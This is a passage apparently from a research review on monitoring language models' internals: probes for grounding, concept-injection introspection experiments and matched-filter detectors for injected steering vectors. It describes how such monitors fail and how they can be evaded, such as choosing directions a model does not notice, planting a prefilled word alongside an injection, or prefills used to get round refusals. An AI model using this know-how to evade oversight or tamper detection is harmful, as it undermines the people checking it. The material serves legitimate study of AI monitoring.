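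The individual figures also need caution, because Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.96 on WikiMIA in this table but 0.78 in the main comparison of nine models. That gap is larger than most of the differences between models.

To find out which layers carry the signal, the researchers added random noise to blocks of layers. Noise in layers 4 to 8 of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct lowered the AUROC by 0.41, while noise in layers 19 to 23 lowered it by 0.05. But noise in the earliest layers caused a large drop in every model they tried, so the first result may only mean that early damage disrupts all later layers. The tests also measured only whether CRM could still classify the passages, not whether the model's own answers depended on the signal.

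### Probes for answers that ignore the image

The same approach can be tried on images. The Mirage study showed that models answer questions about images they never received, but users normally supply the image and want to know whether the model used it. *Mirage Probes* trained probes to detect this in two open-weight models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

The researchers first labelled the responses by running each question with and without the image. They labelled the response with the image a mirage if the response without it gave the same answer in similar words, and genuine if the model said without the image that it couldn't answer. They dropped the cases where the model invented a different answer without the image.

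A probe could learn differences in the questions' topic and style instead of whether the answer is a mirage. To prevent this, GPT-4o-mini wrote four paraphrases of each question. When one version produced a mirage and another a genuine answer about the same image, the two formed a training pair. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained on these pairs, where guessing would get 50%. The text-only column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that uses only the wording of the response.

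| Model and benchmark | Text only | Activations with the image | Activations with the image minus without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, VQA-RAD (radiology) | 62% | 75% | 97% |
| Ovis, MMMU-Pro | 58% | 65% | 91% |
| Ovis, MedXpertQA | 67% | 68% | 71% |
| Qwen, VQA-RAD (radiology) | 59% | 72% | 96% |
| Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 55% | 58% | 79% |
| Qwen, MedXpertQA | 45% | 57% | 76% |

The probe behind the excellent results in the last column has an unfair advantage, because it receives activations from the run without the image, and the labels depend on what the model writes in that run. If the model replies that it can't see an image, the activations will reflect this, and the probe only has to detect the refusal. A tester with both runs could apply the labelling rule directly, without a probe.

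The middle column is more relevant because it needs only the ordinary run. It beats the text classifier by 1 to 13 points, which is a real signal in the radiology questions but a faint one in some of the others.

The labels are also doubtful. A model that gives the same answer with and without an X-ray may still have used the X-ray when it had one, just as a model can read a fact it also remembers. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* points out that the study has no condition with a wrong image, which would help separate these cases. If the answer stays the same after the tester swaps in another patient's X-ray, it is much harder to argue that the model used the X-ray.

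*Mirage Probes* also proposes two kinds of mirage. In one, the model guesses from the wording of the question. In the other, it builds something like a false image internally and describes that. The main evidence is that the probes work best on radiology questions, where the wording gives few clues to the answer. But probes trained only on questions that seemed to require an image stayed around 60% accurate. The paper presents the two kinds as a hypothesis, which seems right, since nobody has yet shown that changing the supposed false image changes the answer.

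### Swapping the signal between prompts

None of these results shows whether the model uses the signal the probe reads. Steering is the usual way to check, but a large enough push along a direction can change the output even if the model never uses that direction in normal operation.

In a stricter test, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026, *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*) gave models false claims with different degrees of authority, such as "The grass is definitely purple" and "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple", and then asked what colour the grass was. Qwen2.5-7B followed the confident claim 90% of the time and the rumour 14% of the time.

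They looked for a direction that represents this difference in authority. To avoid confusing it with the choice between memory and context, they used prompts where the claim was true, so both sources gave the same answer. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for low-authority prompts from the average for high-authority ones, then scaled the result to length 1 to get the direction s.

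Pushing hard along the direction raised Qwen's rate of following rumours from 14% to 76%, and a push the other way cut its rate of following confident claims from 90% to 6%.

The stricter test uses only values that occur naturally. For two prompts that differ only in authority, the researchers measured how far each activation extends along s. They then gave the low-authority prompt the value from the high-authority prompt and left everything else about the activation alone:

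h′_low = h_low + (z_high − z_low)s, where z = s·h

They made the opposite swap too, and repeated both at eight layers. The score is how much the two swaps together shrink the difference in behaviour:

gap closure = (rise for low authority + fall for high authority) / original gap

Gap closure was 68% for Qwen, 56% for Llama-3.1-8B and 30% for OLMo-2-7B, while swaps along random directions did almost nothing. For example, if the swaps move the two rates from 90% and 14% to 64% and 40%, the gap shrinks from 76 points to 24, a gap closure of 68%. If authority worked entirely through this direction, the swaps would exchange the two rates completely, and gap closure would be 200%. On average, each swap therefore moved behaviour about 34% of the way to a full exchange in Qwen, 28% in Llama and 15% in OLMo.

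So the direction accounts for part of the effect of authority, but most of the effect doesn't depend on it. The evidence is strongest for Qwen, where the swap had seven times the effect of the best control direction matched to the normal spread of the activations. The ratio was only 1.2 in Llama, and the difference was marginal in OLMo.

### Directions that work on only one kind of question

A tester would like to find a direction once and use it everywhere. To check whether this is possible, Shih and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen with questions about what objects are made of.

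| Questions | Gap closure with their own direction | Gap closure with the other task's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | 57.4% | 8.5% |
| Colours | 73.6% | 21.4% |

Most of the effect disappeared when the direction came from the other task, but the values along the direction transferred much better. Inserting values measured on colour questions along the materials direction closed 68.4% of the gap. Average values for high and low authority worked about as well as values from individual prompts. The model may therefore use a similar measure of a claim's authority in both tasks but store it along different directions.

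Questions about American states and about countries showed the clearest gap between how well a direction detected authority and how much it affected the model's choice of source. A direction learned on one set of questions separated high from low authority on the other almost perfectly, with an AUROC between 0.995 and 1.000 at every layer. But swapping values along that direction had almost no effect on which source the model followed, and the largest effects at any layer were 0.014 and 0.038.

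The contrast is a little exaggerated, because these swaps changed one layer at a time and the earlier ones changed eight. Single-layer swaps were also weaker on the colour questions. Still, anyone who looked only at the AUROC would have concluded that the model relied on the direction.

The AttriWiki probe has not been tested this way. One could take pairs of prompts, one that the model answers from memory and one that it answers from the passage, swap their activations' values along the probe's direction w, and check whether the model changes its source. If it doesn't, the probe may still predict the source well by reading a signal that doesn't cause the model's choice. But such a probe can fail without warning when circumstances change, and training a model to score well on it may change the probe's reading without changing the model's behaviour.

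### Correct information behind a wrong answer

A model sometimes gives a wrong answer even though it holds the right evidence internally. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) studied this with prompts that assign a task to each of eight people or things, such as "paint" to the pilot and "sing" to the baker. The assignments are followed by 64 random tokens as a distraction, then a question about one of the assignments. The pairings are random and new each time, so the model can't have learned them in training.

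The researchers trained probes to read the correct task from the activations and tested them on the questions that the models got wrong. Across 14 models, the probes were right about 32% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing at random among the eight tasks. To check that the probes weren't only picking up a recently mentioned word, the researchers kept the list the same and asked about each entry in turn. The probes identified the matching task about half the time on average, while a probe that tracked only recent words would have been right 12.5% of the time. Results ranged from 11% to 98% across models.

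In these failures, the activations contain the input evidence, but that evidence doesn't determine the output. A probe would correctly find the evidence, so a tester might wrongly conclude that the answer was grounded in it.

The same study also pushed the activations away from the answer the model was giving and towards the one the probe had read, without using any information about which was correct. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by 17 percentage points on average. Random pushes of the same size corrected far fewer errors. The unused information was therefore close enough to the model's decision to be used.

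The push also made between 3% and 36% of the previously right answers wrong. In a separate replication with four smaller models, however, it fixed only 19% of the errors at most. Even pushing towards the known correct answer fixed only 13% to 38%, so a perfect probe would have made little difference there. Ravulapalli and colleagues conclude that the problem in those models was where they intervened, because a probe can sometimes read the answer at a layer where changing it doesn't affect what the model writes.

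## Asking the model whether its state was altered

Customers of a closed model can't run probes on its activations, but they can ask the model whether anything has altered its internal state. The answer is hard to trust because a model can write a convincing one by imitating how people describe their thoughts in its training text, without drawing on its own internal state. To test whether such answers carry any information about that state, researchers deliberately alter the model's activations and then ask.

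### Injecting a known concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran this test on nine Claude models at Anthropic, in a study that first appeared in 2025. The method, concept injection, works like this:

1. Choose a word, such as "bread". Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its activations just before it replies.
2. Subtract the average activations for the same prompt with other words. The difference is the vector for bread.
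3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials.
4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. From just before this question until the end of the reply, add the vector to the residual stream at one layer.
5. Run control trials with the same text and no vector.
6. Have a second model judge the replies. A reply passes if it is coherent, claims a detection, names the right concept, and makes the claim before it mentions the concept.

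The judge checks that the model reports the injection before it mentions the injected concept, because a steered model might start writing about bread and then infer the injection from its own words. Golden Gate Claude could likewise have inferred that it was being steered after writing a few sentences about bridges.

Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails |
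|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | A model claims knowledge it doesn't have |
| Grounding | A different internal state would have led to a different description | A model correctly calls itself a transformer, but only because training taught it to |
| Internality | The state affects the description inside the network, not through text the model has already written | A model notices that it keeps mentioning bridges |
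| Metacognitive representation | The model represents the fact that it is in this state before reporting it | A model begins "I am thinking about" and the vector supplies the word "love" |

The evidence for the last criterion is indirect. A tendency to write "bread" doesn't by itself make the model answer "yes" when asked about injected thoughts, so Lindsey argues that the model must first have registered something about its own state.

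Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed about 20% of the time at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. The production models gave no false positives in 100 control trials.

A model with an actual false positive rate of 3% would still get through 100 control trials without an error about one time in twenty. If somebody had tampered with 10 of 1,000 conversations, asking the model would catch about two of them, and a 3% false positive rate would add about 30 false alarms. The 20% detection rate is optimistic, because Lindsey picked the layer and strength that worked best, and a tester can't choose where somebody else injects a vector.

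### How the reports fail

When the injection was weak, the model usually denied noticing anything. When it was strong, the injected concept dominated the reply. With a vector for "dust", for example, the model described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one.

Some of the model's denials revealed the injection. After an injection of "ocean", the model replied that it detected no injected thought and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". In another case, the model denied an injection, mentioned "my typical amphitheaters", and then changed its answer to yes. The changed answer would be useful to a tester, but it fails the internality criterion because the model could have inferred the injection from its own text.

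The model's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, the model said yes in 20% of the control trials and 42% of the trials with an injection. Only 2 of the 50 replies with an injection hinted at the injected concept. A customer who asks casually will therefore get many false alarms and almost no useful detail.

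### Telling an injected word from a written one

An injected vector for "bread" might make the model misread its prompt as containing the word. To test this, Lindsey showed the models a sentence and injected an unrelated concept at the positions of its words. Lindsey then asked them either to say which word they were thinking about or to copy the sentence.

For the first question, a judge matched the model's answer to one of ten words, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. For the second, only an exact copy counted. All the models answered both questions correctly at well above the chance rate, so the injection had not overwritten the text. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. But the result was fragile, since removing the instruction "Answer immediately" made the Opus models much worse.

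### Disowning a planted word

Developers can write the beginning of a model's reply, a technique known as prefilling. People also use prefills to get around a model's refusals, so it would help if the model could recognise words it had not chosen.

Lindsey asked a model for the first word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but filled in a random word, such as "bread", as its answer. Lindsey then asked whether it had meant to say that word. Models usually replied that it was an accident.

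When Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" at the positions of the original sentence, before the planted answer, Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own more often and even made up a reason for it. A vector for a different word didn't have this effect, and neither did injecting the bread vector after the planted answer. The model's response must therefore have depended on something it had computed before the word appeared, not just on rereading the conversation and seeing that "bread" doesn't fit.

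This is probably the most natural of Lindsey's experiments, because nobody told the model about injections. It also shows that someone who can alter the activations can defeat the check by planting a word and making the model say it intended that word.

The best layer for this effect was just over halfway through the network, and injecting at the layer that worked best in the other experiments had no effect. Lindsey takes this as a sign that models have several narrow mechanisms for reporting on themselves instead of one general ability.

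### Signals that fade in the final layers

Researchers outside Anthropic can't inject vectors into Claude, so they have used open-weight models. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) made the test stricter by injecting a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange, then removing the vector before asking about the injection. A transformer stores part of its computation on earlier text to avoid repeating it, so the injection could still affect the answer, but only through what was stored. They also fixed the text of the first exchange so that the model's own words couldn't reveal the injection.

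They also read the probability of "yes" directly instead of sampling replies. It was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Anyone sampling replies would have concluded that the model did not detect the injection.

They then added a document to the prompt explaining how a transformer can access its earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. Filler text of the same length had only a minor effect with this question, so the document's content mattered.

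The logit lens showed how the probability of "yes" changed from layer to layer. The injection covered layers 21 to 42 of 64. A difference between injected and clean runs appeared at around layer 48 and peaked near layer 60, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% under injection. That probability fell sharply in the last two or three layers. A tester with access to activations could therefore look for a signal that doesn't appear in the model's reply.

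The document did not help every model. The table gives balanced accuracy for the same question, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

A score of 37.9% means the injection made Llama less likely to answer yes. Nobody could have predicted this from the Qwen results, so a tester would have to calibrate the wording separately for each model.

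In another version, the researchers falsely told the model that they had fine-tuned its weights and asked whether it detected the change. With the document included, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 84% on this question, compared with 70% when the prompt described the injection correctly. The model seems to have detected that something was different, but not what the researchers had done.

### Noticing an injection without identifying it

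A model that reports an injection may fail to identify the injected concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of its coherent replies, depending on the layer, and Llama in 4.3% to 31.7%. Neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

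Neither model gave a false positive, but Qwen had only 30 control trials and Llama had only 50. Qwen's false positive rate could still be nearly 10%.

The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. Even excluding "apple", the wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected words. If the models had partial access to the concept, we would expect near misses, such as "sea" for "ocean".

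Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up the rest, apart from cases where the vector itself pushes them to write the right word. Three further experiments support this:

- They replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the injected word. This raised Qwen's rate of correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points but its detection rate by at most 11.4.
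- They stopped the injection before the model began its reply. Detection hardly changed, but at later injection layers the model mentioned the concept much less often.
- They measured when each guess appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones took about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

An earlier result from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues seems to point the other way. When they asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to pick the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine, its late layers favoured the right one well above chance. With the best prompt, it almost always identified programming but never cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that the vector's effects persist, not that the model recognises them as an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that limit.

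A model may be right that its state was altered even when it invents the concept it names, so the two claims deserve different weight.

### A circuit that suppresses the default "no"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, looks for the parts of the network that produce these detections. It studies Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, using the same general approach as attribution graphs.

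The circuit it describes has two stages. "Gate" features in the later layers promote "no", the model's default answer. "Evidence carrier" features in the layers soon after the injection respond to the disturbance and suppress the gates, making "yes" more likely. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on a common set of gates. This fits well with a model being able to detect a change without identifying it. Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers.

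The circuit is absent from the base model, the version before any training as an assistant. Its replies reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training, the false alarms disappeared after training on pairs of better and worse replies. Training only on examples of good replies did not produce the ability to detect injections. The training pairs weren't about injected thoughts, so the ability must have developed as a side effect.

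Later training also teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states. Removing the direction associated with refusals from Gemma's activations raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. This suggests that the model can detect more than it ordinarily reports. If tampering is rare, however, false positives at a rate of 7.3% would far outnumber the real cases. Researchers can also fine-tune a model to report steering.

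### Testing for a general push towards "yes"

A vector could raise the rate of "yes" answers without the model detecting anything. It might make the model more agreeable, or less sure of its usual "no".

Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the rate of "yes" did not rise. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a similar result on plain factual questions, where the probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. But on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability of "yes" rose by up to 25.8 points. With several of their prompts, it changed more on these questions than on the one about injection. An injection may therefore affect answers more when the model is unsure.

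Lederman and Mahowald asked questions that are harder because they keep the setting of the original experiment. In one, Qwen had to say whether a researcher had injected a thought into another model. At many layers, it answered yes as often as when asked about itself, which suggests that the prompt and the vector together bias it toward yes. Even at one of the better layers, it claimed in 29% of coherent replies to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

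At the layers where the question about another model produced few yeses, none of these rates was as high as the rate for the original question. So the bias seems to explain only some of the detections. A tester who sees a "yes" should at least ask a few absurd questions in the same format.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests the same objection by intervening inside the network. Gemma detected 242 of 500 concepts fairly often and the rest rarely. If a single "yes" direction explained the difference, swapping the two groups' values along the direction that best separated their averages should have swapped their detection rates. For the easily detected concepts, this swap lowered detection from 66.1% to 39.0%, but swapping everything except that direction lowered it nearly as much, to 44.4%.

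In a second test, the researchers took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between them, and then its opposite. If detection depended on a single direction that pushes the model towards "yes", the opposite direction should push it towards "no". But both versions triggered detection in 23.3% of the pairs, so a single direction can't be the whole explanation, although one clearly matters.

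### The gaslight control

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a different objection. In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state is unusual in every injection trial and normal in every control trial. A model that detects anything unusual will therefore give the same answers as one that detects changes to its activations.

To separate the two, an added set of trials, called the gaslight condition, made only the prompt strange. The prompt included statements such as "You are obsessed with olives" and "Nothing matters except olives", with a different concept each time. The activations were left unchanged, so a model that can recognise an injection should not report one.

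The test had two versions. In the two-way version, as in Lindsey's experiment, the model could answer only that the researcher had injected a thought or had not. The table shows the share of trials in which the model claimed an injection.

| Model | Nothing done | Vector injected | Obsession created by the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
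| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

The third column shows that a strange prompt made Gemma claim an injection more than four times as often as a real injection did, although Gemma looks reliable in the first two columns.

The two-way design is a little unfair, because a model that detects the strange prompt can report it only by claiming an injection. The three-way design fixes this. The researcher tells the model that they may inject a thought, manipulate the prompt or do nothing, and the model has to identify which happened. These are the results with one of the two prompts Singh and colleagues tried.

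| Model | What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| | Injected a vector | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| | Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Nothing | 43.0% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| | Injected a vector | 39.6% | 30.3% | 30.2% |
| | Manipulated the prompt | 32.2% | 30.1% | 34.8% |

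The smaller Llama performed close to chance. The larger one usually noticed an injection but was almost as likely to attribute it to the prompt as to its activations. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect irregularity in general, and that none of the models that could detect injections could reliably distinguish manipulation of the prompt from manipulation of the activations.

That seems right for these models, but Llama-3.1-70B may have had some relevant information, since it claimed an injection more often after a real one (40.2%) than after a manipulated prompt (17.3%). It also answered "nothing" in 55% of the trials where the prompt openly told it to be obsessed with something, though it could have answered correctly just by reading the prompt. Results from a model that fails at this don't show much about detecting injections. Singh and colleagues also could not test the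 Claude models that had done best in Lindsey's study.

The objection matters because a strange prompt is part of the input. A tester who asks a model whether its state was altered wants to know whether something internal is driving its output, but a "yes" from Gemma could just as well mean that a user wrote something odd.

Singh and colleagues add that a model that passed the three-way test might still not be introspecting in the full sense, since a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a vector grew too long could also pass. Such a rule would still work well as a tamper alarm, so this point matters more for theories of introspection than for testers.

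### Reports of following memory or context

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) also examined whether models can report if they are relying on memory or on the prompt. They used questions with a false claim attached, for example that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how strongly the model's activations represented the remembered answer ("Paris") and the prompt's answer ("Rome"). They sorted each score into three levels, showed the model 30 examples labelled with their level, and asked it to predict the level for new questions. They took success as a sign that a model can monitor its own beliefs.

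Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to make the same predictions using only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". Embeddings are the fixed vectors that represent words before any layer processes them.

| Model and score | Model's own predictions | Classifier given two names | Always choosing the commonest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, remembered answer | 46% | 50% | 42% |
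| Llama 3 70B, answer in the prompt | 54% | 55% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, remembered answer | 48% | 57% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B, answer in the prompt | 42% | 50% | 57% |

The classifier matched or beat the models in every row. A plausible reason is that some names are much more common than others in training text, and facts about famous things are harder to change in a model. A model could make the same inference from the question without examining its own state.

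The comparison is slightly uneven, because the classifier trained on 450 questions and the models saw 30. It shows that the models' scores aren't evidence of access to their own states, but it doesn't rule out such access. The scores were also poor, as the last column shows.

A second test in the paper removes the clues in the text. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) had shown models sentences about right and wrong conduct and asked them to predict a number computed from their own activations. Singh and colleagues repeated this with a number based on a direction in the activations unrelated to the sentences' meaning. The models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common answer. Knowing what is in the activations would have helped equally in both versions, so the models in the original test had probably been judging the sentences by their meaning.

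This makes a model's own statement that it "used the document" or "answered from memory" weak evidence unless a rerun supports it.

### Finding the injection among ten positions

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues answered several of these objections by changing the question. They showed models a list of ten unrelated words or word fragments, each with a label. They injected a concept vector at one position, or nowhere, and asked for the label of the affected position or "none". The text was identical with and without the injection.

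They scored only the first token, taking whichever permitted answer the model rated most likely. The model therefore had no earlier words of its own to learn from, and no judge had to interpret a free-form reply. They used digits, letters and number words as labels, each in order and shuffled. The table gives averages over these six arrangements. Guessing the position at random would be right 10% of the time.

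| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

A push towards "yes" can't explain these results, because it might make a model more willing to name a position but wouldn't lead it to the right one. Zou and colleagues note that Hahami and colleagues (2025) had already found that yes-or-no tests partly measure such a push, while a harder task with ten sentences avoided this problem.

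Two further controls test simpler explanations. In the first, the researchers injected random directions of the same length as the concept vectors. With digits in order, the models found the right position 0.8%, 6.7% and 0.0% of the time, compared with 48%, 72% and 84% for concept vectors. They also named a position about as rarely as they did with no injection. The size of the disturbance alone was therefore not enough to trigger a report.

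This refines the idea that detection is content-agnostic. The name a model gives to an injected concept may be a guess, but whether it notices the injection depends heavily on the vector's direction. Lindsey had similarly found that Opus 4.1 noticed very strong random vectors in only 9 of 100 trials. Someone trying to avoid detection could look for a direction the model doesn't notice.

In the second control, the researchers injected nothing and replaced one of the ten words with the word for the concept. The models picked out that position between 1% and 11% of the time, so the concept's presence in the text did not produce the effect. But the other words were unrelated to each other, so the new word did not stand out, and even a model that was very good at noticing odd text would have failed this test.

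The study has no trials in which the prompt alone puts the model in an unusual state, so it doesn't answer the gaslight objection. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection if the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it. That use of the word is reasonable under Lindsey's criteria, but a tester still needs to know whether the model would also report an anomaly when given a strange prompt.

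The conditions were also favourable. The researchers screened the models' English vocabulary and kept the 300 concepts that each model located best. At the first or fourth layer, they added vectors three to six times as long as the activations they were altering. Real steering might be weaker or start at a later layer. Llama's false alarms were also a serious problem. With shuffled digits, it named a position in 26 of the 30 prompts without an injection.

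### Gate heads and router heads

Zou and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. They ran the same prompt with and without an injection and copied the outputs of selected heads from one run into the other.

In the middle layers, the researchers found sets of 32 heads, which they call gate heads, that affect whether the model reports a position at all. Copying these heads' outputs from an injected run into a clean one made the model more likely to name a position. Copying their clean outputs into an injected run made it more likely to answer "none". Gate heads are not known to be the same as the gate features in Gemma 3 27B, which promote a "no".

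In each model, one or two "router heads" in a later layer help choose which position the model names. When the researchers made these heads attend to a different position, the model most often named that position instead.

To separate the two roles, they started from a clean run and replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs with those from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in only 3% to 5%. But replacing the router heads' outputs did not fully restore reports when the gate heads' outputs were clean. So a model can hold information about where a change occurred and still answer "none".

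In these experiments, changing the internal signal also changed the report, which is a standard many probes don't meet. To settle the gaslight question, researchers could give the same models a prompt that creates an obsession and record the gate heads' outputs. If the heads respond to the prompt as they do to a vector, a tester can't use their signal to tell whether the cause was the input or a change to the activations.

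## Building a detector for injected vectors

Models that haven't been trained to report injections miss most of them, and some report one when only the prompt is strange. A tester who can work with the activations can instead train the model to report injections or build a separate detector that reads the activations. Both approaches depend on how far an injection moves the activations compared with how much they vary without one.

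### The best test for a known vector

Suppose the activations at one layer and token follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution across ordinary prompts, with mean μ and covariance Σ. The covariance describes how much they vary in each direction. Steering adds αv, which shifts the mean but leaves the spread alone. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, show that the best test for a known v is then a matched filter, a standard tool for finding a known signal in noise:

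s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h′ − μ)

The test subtracts the expected activation, gives less weight to directions that normally vary a lot, and measures how far the rest extends along v. No other test catches more injections at the same false positive rate. The average score on steered inputs exceeds the average on clean ones by this many standard deviations:

d′ = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

A vector's direction therefore matters as much as its length. If activations normally vary with a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, adding a vector of length 2 gives a d′ of 0.2 along the first and 2 along the second.

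A d′ of 2 gives an AUROC of about 0.92, but at a 1% false positive rate the test catches only about 37% of injections. Keeping false positives to 1% requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the clean average, which is higher than the average steered score. If somebody had tampered with 10 of 1,000 conversations, the tester would catch about four and wrongly flag about ten others. Doubling the strength of the injection raises the share caught to 95%, and halving it lowers the share to 9%.

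### When the tester doesn't know the vector

A tester rarely knows which vector someone else injected. The table shows how much not knowing the vector lowers the detection rate under the same Gaussian assumptions, with d′ = 2 and a 1% false positive rate.

| What the tester knows | What the test uses | Injections caught |
|---|---|---|
| The vector and its sign | s | 37% |
| The vector but not its sign | The size of s, positive or negative | 28% |
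| That it is one of 500 unrelated vectors | The largest of 500 scores | About 3% |
| Nothing | The total distance from μ | Just over 1% |

The last test adds up the deviation in every direction:

D² = (h′ − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h′ − μ)

Gemma 2 9B's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions. On clean inputs, D² averages 3,584 with a standard deviation of about 85, and an injection with d′ = 2 raises that average by only 4. To catch 37% of injections using D², the tester would need a d′ of about 13.

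Real activations are also not Gaussian, and their expected value depends on the prompt. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) drops the Gaussian assumption and trains a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on activations. A more accurate model of normal activations could help a tester detect injections. However, the paper uses its model to keep steered activations close to normal ones, which could also make an injection harder to find.

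### Training a model to report injections

Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven open-weight models to detect vectors injected into them. They made vectors for 500 concepts much as Lindsey did, then added each one at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the network, at six strengths.

In half of the detection examples, the model had to report the injection and name the concept. A quarter paired an injection with a prompt that suggested a different concept. The rest had either a random vector of similar length or no injection, and the correct answer was that the model detected nothing. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other skills.

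They then tested the models on 121 new concepts.

| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Named the concept after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

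No model gave a false positive on clean inputs in the standard evaluation, but its 125 clean trials were too few to rule out a rate of 2%. In a separate test of different injection positions, Gemma's false positive rate was 4% to 6%. The controls also had no gaslight condition, so they don't show whether training stops models from confusing strange prompts with altered activations.

Gemma detected none of the injections at strength 0.5, 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2. Fonseca Rivera and Africa take this steep rise as support for the formula, but the match is only rough because the trained model has a sharper threshold than a matched filter. A matched filter that caught 56% and 94% at the two higher strengths would also catch about 29% at strength 0.5 and wrongly flag about 10% of clean inputs.

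### Why training covers only similar vectors

There are many ways to compute a steering vector for the same concept. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tried several on a trained model, keeping the vectors' length constant, and compared each vector's direction with that of the vector from the method used in training.

| How they computed the vector | Cosine similarity to the training method | Detected |
|---|---|---|
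| Difference of cluster centres | 0.91 | 96% |
| Weights of a logistic regression probe | 0.86 | 91% |
| Weights of a ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| Direction of greatest variation (PCA) | 0.29 | 1% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

A matched filter would behave the same way, since it responds only to the component of an injected vector along its template. It would therefore miss most vectors from the lower half of the table, though the transfer test did not measure whether those vectors still steered the model as intended.

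The training data probably explains some of the narrowness, because it taught the models to answer "no" to random vectors. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, instead trained Qwen2.5-7B to report when a random direction had replaced its activations at the first three tokens. On 100 directions absent from the training data, the model reported every replacement, and it gave no false alarms in 100 clean trials. Replacing an activation may be easier to detect than adding to it, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a model can learn to report unfamiliar directions if its training rewards that.

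Some models can detect random disturbances to their activations without being trained to do so. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models by disturbing every layer while they read one of two sentences. When the disturbance was strong enough, all eight identified the affected sentence at least about 80% of the time, and most were always right. But when shown a single undisturbed sentence, they wrongly reported a disturbance in up to 12.6% of trials.

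### Rotation towards a shared direction

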